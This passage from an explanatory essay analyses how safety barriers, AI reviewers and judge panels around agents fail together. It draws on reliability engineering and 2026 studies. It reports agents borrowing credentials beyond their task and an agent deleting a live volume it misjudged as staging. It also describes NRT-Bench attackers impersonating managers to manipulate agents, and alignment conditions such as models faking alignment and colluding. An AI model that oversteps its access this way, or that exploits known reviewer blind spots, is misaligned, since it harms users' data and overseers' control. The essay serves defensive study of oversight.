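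The sum runs from step $t_d$, when the agent leaves its expected course, to step $t_r$, when it returns to acceptable performance. Each term is the time the step took divided by the normal time, multiplied by $g_t$, which measures how far planning effort, physical effort and risk exceed those of undisturbed runs at the same stage. The sum is divided by $W$, the work that would normally have remained when the trouble began. If an agent has 10 units of work left and takes five steps to recover, each at twice the normal time and with $g_t=3$, its recovery cost is 5 × 2 × 3 / 10 = 3.

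Among successful runs, physical disturbances raised the recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. The methods Reflexion and CoPAL had almost the same success rate (56.3% and 55.8%), but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8. Anyone choosing between them by success rate would have missed this difference, much as the pharmacy's managers missed how stretched their system was.

The study also quantifies graceful extensibility. As the evaluators increase the stress, they compare progress, recovery cost, stability and safety violations with minimum standards, and average the worst of these results to get a margin. The agent's stress capacity is the highest stress at which this margin is not negative. The result depends on the standards the evaluators chose and on a language model that scores the agent's progress.

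It is also narrower than what Woods had in mind. His resilient teams anticipate bottlenecks and bring in new resources, whereas evaluators calculate this margin from outside, using comparison runs. An agent could score well without noticing that it was close to failure. Neither this study nor Roig's tests whether agents notice that they are getting closer to failure and slow down or ask for help. The PocketOS agent had no gradual decline to notice, because a single request did the damage. The graceful extension in that case came from the people who rebuilt the bookings by hand.

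### Learning from near misses

Agents suit Safety-II better than hospitals do in that their work-as-done is easier to observe. Observers on a ward have to follow busy people around, and those people may behave differently when watched. An agent's scaffold can record every tool call. The reason for a call won't always be clear from the record, but reviewers can see whether the agent departed from the expected route.

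It is difficult to get anybody to read successful runs. If an agent borrows a credential it should not have, finishes the task and does no damage, most measures would record this near miss as a success. The benchmark that Roig used graded only the outcome. The agent will not normally learn from the near miss either, since using a model does not retrain it. Somebody has to notice the workaround and change the instructions, the tools or the training. People found most of the silent failures in Wu's assistant by reading its output, which suggests that reading successful runs could be worthwhile.

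Woods describes companies that run large internet services, accept small failures as a way to learn, and review each one without blame. A team could review its agents' odd successes in the same way. Reading logs at random would be a poor way to find the rare ones. If an agent uses a credential from outside its task in one run out of 1,000, somebody who reads 900 runs has about a 41% chance of seeing no case. A program could search every log for such credentials, but only after somebody had thought of that workaround.

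There is little evidence that any of this would make agents safer. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* used its measurements to modify agents, and their recovery costs fell, but this was in simulation and by the study's own metrics. It also found that improving one aspect of resilience usually worsened another. Neither it nor Roig's study counted accidents at a company that had changed its agents after studying successful runs, which is the kind of evidence Cooper asked for.

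## What it means for barriers to be independent

Most developers protect agents by adding barriers, and the case for adding imperfect ones is that the miss rates of independent barriers multiply. If two independent barriers each miss 10% of hazards, 1% get past both. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai extend this to ten safeguards in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If each fails 10% of the time and they are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is no better than having one safeguard.

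Dung and Mai compare ten mediocre safeguards with a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. The ten together are 100 million times less likely to fail than the single one if their failures are independent, and ten times more likely if their failures are perfectly correlated. So Leveson's criticism that the Swiss cheese model assumes independence matters a great deal in practice. Real barriers fall between these extremes, and a few formulas from statistics and reliability engineering help to work out where.

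### Two barriers and one correlation

Call the proportion of hazards that a barrier fails to stop its miss rate, $p$. For each hazard, score the barrier 1 if it misses and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is $p$, and the variance of the scores is $p(1-p)$. If two barriers have the same miss rate, their covariance is the rate at which both miss minus $p^2$, the rate that independence would give. The correlation $r$ is the covariance divided by the variance, so

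$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

Correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor for good barriers than for weak ones. A correlation of 0.1 roughly doubles it for the weak pair but multiplies it by about 100 for the good pair. If each barrier has miss rate $p$ and their correlation is $r$, the second barrier misses a hazard that the first has missed with probability $p + r(1-p)$, which can't be lower than $r$. So with a correlation of 0.1, a barrier that normally misses one hazard in 1,000 will miss at least one in ten of those the first barrier missed.

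### Why some cases defeat everyone

Two barriers can have correlated failures even if different people built them and never spoke. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), which concerns N-version programming. In this method, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Engineers hoped that programs written separately would fail independently, as hardware components more or less do when they wear out.

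Eckhardt and Lee's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on it. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input. If two teams work separately, their programs both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that turn up in use gives

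$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

A variance can't be negative, so the average pair fails together at least as often as it would if the failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. They gave the example of two similar coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected from independent coins.

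The effect can be much larger for safety checks. Suppose 90% of hazardous commands are easy to recognise, and each barrier misses only 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each barrier misses 82% of those. Every barrier then misses 10% overall (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%), as Dung and Mai's safeguards do. Two barriers together miss 6.8% (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²).

| Number of barriers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with easy and hard cases |
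|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.4% |

The second barrier does badly because the first has already removed most of the easy cases. Hard cases make up 10% of the hazards that reach the first barrier but 82% of those that get past it. Twelve barriers of this kind would be needed to bring the joint miss rate below the 1% that two independent barriers would have.

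Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that two meanings of "independent" are easy to confuse. If you know which case has come up, you learn nothing more about one barrier from the other's miss. But if you don't know the case, a miss is evidence that it is a hard one, so the other barrier will probably miss it too. In their example, with five possible inputs and four possible programs, a single program fails 0.58% of the time and both programs in a pair fail together 0.37% of the time. That joint failure rate is about 110 times what it would be if the programs failed independently.

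When a user asks an agent pipeline to clean up the old branches, almost any reviewer would find the request hard to judge, because it is unclear whether the user means the copies on the server. The request would still be ambiguous if the reviewer were replaced with a model from another company or a colleague who has never seen the project.

Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all the pairs of programs that people might have built. A particular pair can do better, and its two programs may even fail on entirely different inputs. The model is also hard to use for prediction, since estimating an input's difficulty would require many separately written programs. But it does establish that separate development is no reason to expect independent failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence in a 1986 experiment with 27 programs, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026)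 did the same for programs written by AI agents.

Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions, which takes many tests. They calculate that testers need to see about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. Testing two barriers separately takes far fewer tests, but it doesn't measure how often they miss the same hazard. About 150 tests without a miss would show with the same confidence that a single barrier misses less than 3% of hazards, and multiplying 3% by 3% gives a combined rate below one in 1,000 if the barriers miss independently.

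### Barriers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population, so that what is hard for one team is equally hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. They let each version come from its own methodology, such as a different programming language or way of testing, with its own pattern of difficulty. For barriers A and B the formula becomes

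$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose again that each barrier misses 82% of the cases it finds hard and 2% of the rest, but that A's hard cases are a different 10% of the hazards from B's. Each barrier still misses 10% of the hazards overall, but both miss only 0.36%, compared with 1% for independent barriers and 6.8% for barriers with the same hard cases.

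Littlewood and colleagues caution that negative covariance may be little more than a mathematical curiosity. They argue that nobody could justify assuming it in a real application without evidence about the versions themselves. A milder conclusion is easier to defend. Two methodologies will nearly always differ somewhat in which inputs their versions tend to fail on, and if the individual failure rates stay the same, any such difference makes the average pair more reliable than Eckhardt and Lee's formula suggests.

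A weak barrier that fails independently of the first can be as useful as a strong one that tends to miss the same cases. In the example with easy and hard cases, adding a second barrier of the same kind, which stops 90% of hazards, cuts the miss rate from 10% to 6.8%. A barrier that missed 68% of all hazards, easy and hard alike, would do the same. Dung and Mai accordingly recommend that researchers often prefer safety techniques with unusual failures to ones that fail less often. But if the independent barrier missed 80% of hazards, the pair would miss 8%, and a second barrier of the same kind would be better.

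Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to spread a fixed number of versions across methodologies when only one version has to work. With five versions and three equally good methodologies, splitting them two, two and one is better than three, one and one. A team with five checks on its agent should therefore be wary of making three of them prompts to the same model.

### Common causes and the floor they set

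Besides difficulty, barriers can fail together because a single fault disables all of them, such as a blocked pipe that feeds two pressure sensors. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a cascade, by contrast, the failure of one barrier causes the next to fail, as when an intruder gets past a login and then switches off the alarm. The nuclear industry has studied common causes since the 1970s because they can defeat redundancy completely.

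The standard way to calculate their effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It splits a component's failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause, and $\beta$ is the proportion with a shared cause. The engineers' version uses failure rates and intervals between tests. For barriers that each miss a proportion $p$ of hazards, a simplified version is

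$$P(\text{all } n \text{ miss}) \approx \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)\,p\right]^n$$

Adding barriers shrinks the second term quickly but doesn't change the first, so the joint miss rate can't fall below $\beta p$. If each barrier misses 10% and a tenth of its misses have a shared cause, two barriers together miss 1.8% and three miss 1.1%. Adding seven more lowers the rate only to 1.0%.

Changing how the components vote doesn't reduce common-cause failure either. Rausand and Lundteigen compare a pair in which one working component is enough with a group of three in which two must work. The independent term is three times larger for the group of three, but the common-cause term is the same for both.

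IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of 37 questions for choosing $\beta$. The checklist gives values between 0.5% and 5% for logic units and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry out the safety action. Even at 0.5%, Dung and Mai's ten safeguards would all fail together about one time in 2,000, which is five million times as often as if they were independent.

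These values are for industrial equipment and are rough even there. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. An older checklist, by Humphreys, can give values from about 0.1% to 30%, and it weights procedures most heavily, followed by physical separation. Two language models reading the same prompt have very little separation of any kind, so the figures for valves could be far too low for them.

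The beta-factor model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every barrier. In the example with easy and hard cases, by contrast, each extra barrier still catches 18% of the hard cases that reach it. These two situations can be hard to tell apart. The correlation between any two barriers in that example is 0.64. If instead 6.6% of hazards got past every barrier, and each barrier independently missed 3.6% of the rest, each barrier would still miss 10%, any two together would miss 6.8%, and the correlation would be 0.64. But ten barriers together would miss 6.6% of hazards instead of 1.4%.

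Testing the barriers only in pairs would give identical results in both situations. Eckhardt and Lee had this sort of problem in mind when they doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture the dependence among several programs. To know how ten barriers perform together, a team has to test them together, or at least find out what makes the hard cases difficult.

### The effective number of judges

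Some developers use a panel of models as a single review step and take a majority vote. Statisticians have a simple measure of how much correlation reduces the value of such a panel, which comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys. When $k$ votes have an average correlation of $r$, the variance of their mean is $1+(k-1)r$ times what it would be if they were independent. The effective number of votes is therefore

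$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.4, the formula gives 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1. Adding more judges can't raise the effective number above $1/r$, which is 2.5 here. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models and got a similar result.

The effective number measures how much information a vote contains. Treating it as the number of independent barriers in a pipeline gives the wrong joint miss rate. For example, ten barriers with a correlation of 0.64 have an effective number of about 1.5, and 1.5 independent barriers with a miss rate of 10% each would together miss about 3.3% of hazards. The two situations just described both have this effective number, but their joint miss rates are 1.4% and 6.6%.

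A majority vote and a series of barriers fail in different ways. A vote goes wrong when more than half the judges are wrong, and blocking a harmless command counts as being wrong. When any one barrier can stop a command, a hazard gets through only if every barrier misses it. How often that happens depends on the few cases that defeat them all, and an average correlation gives little information about those cases. In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. If they had been equivalent to 2.2 independent judges in series, the figure would have been nearly 9%.

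Adding voters can also make a majority vote less accurate. If more than half of all possible judges would get a case wrong, a larger panel is more likely to get it wrong. Eckhardt and Lee constructed an example in which seven programs had the lowest failure rate and adding more made the system worse. Adding a barrier to a series can't raise the joint miss rate this way, because the new barrier never overrules one that has stopped a command. It does lead to more false alarms, since any barrier can also stop harmless work.

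### What the barriers in a pipeline share

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which makes several components vulnerable to that fault. Finding coupling factors means looking for what the components share, such as design, software, staff, procedures or location. Agent pipelines have their own coupling factors.

| What the barriers share | How they could fail together |
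|---|---|
| Model | The agent and its reviewer misjudge the same command |
| Training data | Models from two companies have learned the same outdated advice about a tool |
| Context | The agent and its reviewer both read a note that wrongly calls a live database a test copy |
| Specification | The code and its tests follow the same mistaken requirement |
| Credentials | One token can delete both the data and the backups |
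| Host | A full disk stops both the monitoring program and the alarm |
| Owner | The person who approves commands also receives the alerts, and is asleep |

In an afternoon, an engineer can list the credentials and machines that two barriers share. Overlap in training data is harder to check, because companies rarely publish enough about what they train on. A team that buys its agent and its reviewer from different developers therefore can't be sure how different the two models are.

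Engineers can remove either the root cause or the coupling factor. For the false note, they could correct it or stop the reviewer from reading it. Correcting the note also prevents independent failures, since the agent would no longer be misled even when it worked alone, but this fixes only one note. Keeping the reviewer from reading any such notes also prevents false notes that nobody has found yet from misleading the reviewer.

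Separation also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Boeing used diverse hardware instead. Anthropic faced a similar trade-off when it withheld tool results from its classifier. This protects the classifier from planted text, but the classifier can't notice when the agent has misread a result.

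### A grid of techniques and conditions

Dung and Mai suggest a more systematic way to look for shared causes. They list the conditions under which a safety technique might fail and then check which techniques each condition would defeat. Their subject is alignment, meaning ways of building AI systems that do what people intend, and they chose seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of the technique, such as a less capable system
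- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models start pretending to be aligned early in their training
- AI systems collude with one another
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly
- judging a result is not much easier than producing it
- what a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it, out of seven |
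|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training rewards the preferred ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
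| Scientist AI | A proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the results | 2 |

All five conditions that defeat human feedback also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. Dung and Mai attribute this largely to the training process that the three share, so a developer who used all three would have much less protection than three independent techniques would give. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since the only condition that defeats both is dangerous generalisation from training. Scientist AI fails under the fewest conditions, but one of them is cost, which also defeats iterated amplification, and neither technique offers any protection if developers won't pay to use it.

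Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and their list of conditions incomplete. Their table and text also disagree in several places. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The text lists extreme capability as a condition under which Scientist AI fails, but the table marks this as unclear. The table and the detailed analysis say that dangerous generalisation can make representation engineering fail, but the discussion says it can't. If the table is right about this, Dung and Mai's preferred pair still has a common weakness.

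A bigger limitation is that a mark in the grid only means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. That chance could be 5% or 95%, and the grid doesn't show how often each condition occurs. Two techniques could have identical marks and rarely fail together, or share only one mark, for a condition that accounts for nearly every disaster. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, evaluations and other safeguards outside the model, which make up most of the barriers in an agent pipeline. Some of the techniques they included may be incompatible.

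The method is nonetheless easy to adapt. A team could list its own barriers down the side of the table and conditions such as "the request is ambiguous", "a file contains planted instructions" and "the agent holds a password it doesn't need" across the top. It could then test each barrier under each condition and replace the marks with miss rates. To estimate the joint miss rate, the team would multiply the miss rates within each condition, weight each product by how often that condition occurs, and add the results.

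The calculation with easy and hard commands was a grid of this kind with only two columns. Such an estimate would usually still be too optimistic, because some ambiguous requests are harder than others, and barriers that tend to fail on the same ones will fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates within the column predicts.

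## Whether AI reviewers fail where the agent fails

A team that asks a second model to check its agent's work hopes the reviewer will notice what the agent missed. Decades before anyone built coding agents, engineers tested a similar idea with separately written programs, to see whether one would work where another failed.

### One mistake in eighteen programs

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without talking to one another. The program decides whether to launch a missile interceptor by checking radar points against 15 conditions, many of them geometric. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The same team later traced most of these shared failures to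 a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in June 2026 for *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models, and asked each model for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs. If their failures were independent, this would be expected on only about 115.

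Nearly all of these coincidences came from one mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. The published counts fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared another ten. The mistake appeared in programs from several of the coding tools and in all three languages. The specification was also ambiguous about how to compare angles, which caused failures in programs by one of Google's models. Even so, none of the eleven programs from Codex failed on any input.

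Voting helped despite the shared mistake. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority output, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible triples never failed. But nearly a third of the triples included at least two programs with the circle mistake, and those triples failed on all 419 inputs.

One very bad program also makes the improvement look larger. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures, and the other two programs in a triple could outvote it on most of those inputs. Without it, the averages would be about 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a triple. Voting is still useful, because a developer often can't tell which program is the bad one, and voting cut the worst case from 10,469 failures to 419.

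*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit with twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. Average reliability rose from 88% for one program to 91% for a majority vote of five. That is 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell to 24% when all five came from the same model. Using a different programming language helped a little, but changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. The programs' failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a second opinion would be most useful.

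Groups of five programs from one model were more reliable than mixed groups, though, reaching 94% on average. This is probably because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that passed the initial tests. A team choosing a reviewer may likewise have to choose between a model that differs from its agent and one that is better.

### Panels of judges

In May 2026, Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

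Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step made the results slightly worse because their errors became more alike. Using models from different companies didn't help much. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with only the best judge from each family was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes.

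Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of question. This comparison probably favours the humans, because Kohli drew their labels at random from the pool for each item, which removes any habits that particular annotators share, and because the human majority defined the correct answer. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes, so ambiguous questions do not explain the whole gap.

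Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (September 2026) reported a similar result in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* for judges that choose the better of two answers. Their main panel of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, was worth 3.5 votes. They also tested companies' larger flagship models.

| Panel | Votes | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
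| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Human annotators on the same items (Kohli) | 10 | about 0.08 | 5.8 |
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Hossain and colleagues found nothing a developer can easily change that explained the shared errors. Judges with the same prompt style were no more alike than judges with different styles. Judges from the same model family shared fewer errors than others on one dataset and more on another. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Retraining a model with a new seed is therefore a poor way to get a second opinion.

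The three leading models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The leading models' errors had little in common with the small models' errors, so adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The small models' votes were more independent partly because they made many mistakes that a better model would not make.

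An earlier, larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

By contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. The two findings may be compatible, since most of the twelve models in their study were fairly weak. A strong model should look distinctive when compared mainly with weak ones, as the leading models did beside the small ones.

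A reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's can flag an error even when both are wrong, as long as their answers differ. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The judge passed wrong answers that matched its own, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. It also marked stronger models down for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A weak model reviewing a stronger agent could therefore miss mistakes they share and flag correct work as wrong.

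### Reviewing code that an agent has already passed

A reviewer in a pipeline sees what the agent has decided to submit, not a random sample of problems. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, reproduced this situation with ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model reviewed 1,090 faulty pieces of code that agents had submitted as finished and, for each one, a correct solution by the same agent to the same request.

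The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty code. The three OpenAI models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. A strict reviewer would stop more mistakes but also reject about half of the correct code.

These scores are low partly because the agents had usually submitted code once it passed their own tests, which had already caught most of the easy bugs. Any second barrier is left with mostly harder cases, so a reviewer's score on a general collection of bugs would overstate how much it adds to the agent's own tests.

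In the same experiment, the ten models tended to fail on the same tasks. Cuadron and Gupta built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects, and the agents worked through each chain without being told about their mistakes. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 16% of the chains and all ten completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of chains of each kind would be less than one. Stronger models mostly completed the requests that weaker models could, plus some harder ones. Replacing the reviewer with a model from another company would probably help little with requests that all ten models fail.

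### Guardrails in a simulated control room

Attacks are a different test, because an attacker looks for weaknesses that may be specific to one model. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) put teams of five agents in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant. One agent commanded the team and another advised on safety, and in each run all five used the same model. An attacker sent the team up to ten messages, sometimes posing as a manager or a supplier. A session counted as harmful if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, so no model had to judge the outcome.

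The agents ran with and without a stack of ten guardrails, such as approval by two agents for serious actions and a lock on forbidden ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the guardrails cut the rate of harmful sessions from 27.1% to 20.2%. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. That rise is small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from fewer than 300 sessions, so it is safer to conclude that the guardrails had no measurable effect on Claude Haiku than that they made it more harmful. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude Haiku more often wrote harmful decisions as ordinary prose, which the guardrails could not recognise as actions.

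The safety adviser is a closer parallel to an AI reviewer. In one scenario with every guardrail on, adding the adviser cut GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 20.8% to 1.4%, while Claude Haiku's rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, the adviser running on Claude Haiku approved many requests that relied on false claims of authority, while the one running on GPT-5.4-mini vetoed the same kind of request, which may explain the difference. Claude Haiku's operators were also most vulnerable to false authority, so the adviser had the same weakness as the agents it was meant to correct. This comparison was the most extreme in the study, with 72 sessions for each figure and a single random seed. Chance could explain Claude Haiku's rise, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two models.

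Lee and colleagues also replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models. Each model failed in 9% to 12% of the sessions. Fifty attacks succeeded against at least one model, and none succeeded against all four. These results are close to what we would expect if the models failed independently, although Lee and colleagues describe the failures as nearly disjoint. If failures were independent at these rates, about 55 attacks would succeed against at least one model, and practically none against all four. About nine would succeed against two or three models, compared with the thirteen observed.

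Near-independence is still much better than the results for judges and programmers. Each model seems to have had its own weak points, such as attackers impersonating managers for GPT-5.4-mini and gradual pressure for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Some of the difference may also be luck, because Lee and colleagues ran each attack only once against each model.

A panel that acted only when all four models agreed would have stopped all 50 successful attacks. Lee and colleagues present this as an upper limit. It assumes that every model would judge a proposed action as well as it behaved when running the plant, and a real attacker could adapt to the whole panel. The replay also doesn't show how much legitimate work such a panel would block.

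### From puzzles to actions

The results for judges apply best to ambiguous requests. Deciding whether "clean up the old branches" permits deletion on the shared server is much like deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is the task Kohli used. If nine models tend to misread the same sentences, an agent and its reviewer may well misread the same instruction. Newer models will not necessarily help, because they may make fewer errors but be more alike in the errors they still make.

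Other dangers are much easier to recognise than the mistakes in these experiments. A reviewer can see that a command deletes a database without knowing how to fix the bug the agent was working on. Low scores in code review therefore don't imply that models are equally bad at spotting destructive commands. The 53% measures whether reviewers can tell if the code is correct, which is a different task from checking whether the agent has permission to run a command.

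Average correlations also give little information about rare, dangerous commands. *NRT-Bench* comes closest to the real task because it involves harmful actions and their consequences. But Lee and colleagues report how often the whole team failed, not how often the adviser approved a harmful action that the operators had already accepted.

A team could measure that rate on its own pipeline by mixing harmful actions that its agent had proposed with harmless ones and giving them to each candidate reviewer. The share of the harmful actions that a reviewer approves is its miss rate after the agent has failed. If the reviewer misses a much smaller share of the harmful actions in a general test set, its errors overlap with the agent's. Real incidents are rare, so the team would probably have to stage many of them in a test environment, and staged dangers may be easier to spot than real ones.

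### What the reviewer can check against

*The Specification as Quality Gate*, a 2026 paper on AI code review, argues that the information a reviewer is given matters as well as the model it uses. A reviewer that has the code but no separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself, so a well-written function that calculates the wrong tax would look fine.

One simple remedy is to hide the agent's conversation from the reviewer, so that the agent's explanations do not sway it. Claude Code's permission classifier works partly this way. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several review arrangements using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. On a score that combines missed errors and false alarms, where 100% is perfect, reviewing in a fresh session got 28.6%, hardly better than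 the 27.1% for reviewing in the original conversation. A second review within the original conversation scored only 21.7%.

Changing the model made more difference. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 43%. Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 of the errors, when about 54 would be expected if their misses were independent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

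Song's figures are rough because a simple program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and Song excluded one set of Claude's reviews because their origin was doubtful. The 57% also comes from one of the best combinations of runs. Other mixed pairs found as few as 45% of the errors, which was still more than any pair of Claude reviews found.

Running the code gives a reviewer evidence that does not come from a model's opinion, but it matters who wrote the tests. Cuadron and Gupta found that tests written by the agents barely reduced the chance of a mistake. Like the tests in Wu's assistant, they probably shared the code's wrong assumptions. The hidden tests in the experiment came from the projects' human developers.

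After each request that failed those hidden tests, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. This raised the proportion of chains that agents completed from 51% to 59%. Starting a new session without the message did not help. For two of the models, naming the failed tests once worked about as well as repeating the bare message three times. The repairs also broke more code that had been working, and over half of the mistakes survived the first attempt. Wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two percentage points.

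A trusted document can do the same for factual claims. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to judge claims that contained an altered number. Without a reference, all three accepted the same false claim 16% of the time, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. When they also received a passage containing the correct fact, all three never accepted the same false claim. On 190 false scientific claims, the number that all three accepted fell from ten to zero. The models' errors remained somewhat correlated, but they were so few that the correlation rarely mattered.

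That test was easy in one respect, because the passage always contained the answer. Zhou and Lin also tried a basic search tool, which found relevant evidence for fewer than half of the false scientific claims. The panel now accepted a claim only if a majority approved it both before and after seeing the search results. It let through about 2% of the false claims, down from 21%, but it also accepted only about a third of the true ones, down from 60%. An agent would be of little use if its reviewer blocked two-thirds of its legitimate actions.

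Giving a judge a reference can also introduce a weakness. In one test, Zhou and Lin gave judges false claims that contradicted themselves. The judges accepted about 1% of these claims without a reference and 14% with one. When the models had a passage to compare against, they apparently checked less carefully whether the claim made sense. A reviewer that checks actions against a policy document might likewise approve a command that follows every rule but makes no sense for the task.

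Often the best way to check an agent's action is to compare it with the current state of the system. An AI reviewer from any company could have accepted the PocketOS agent's guess that the volume belonged only to staging, but a short program could have checked this with Railway before the deletion. For the old branches, a similar program could list what the command would delete and check whether copies existed elsewhere, but only the user could say whether the request included branches on the server.

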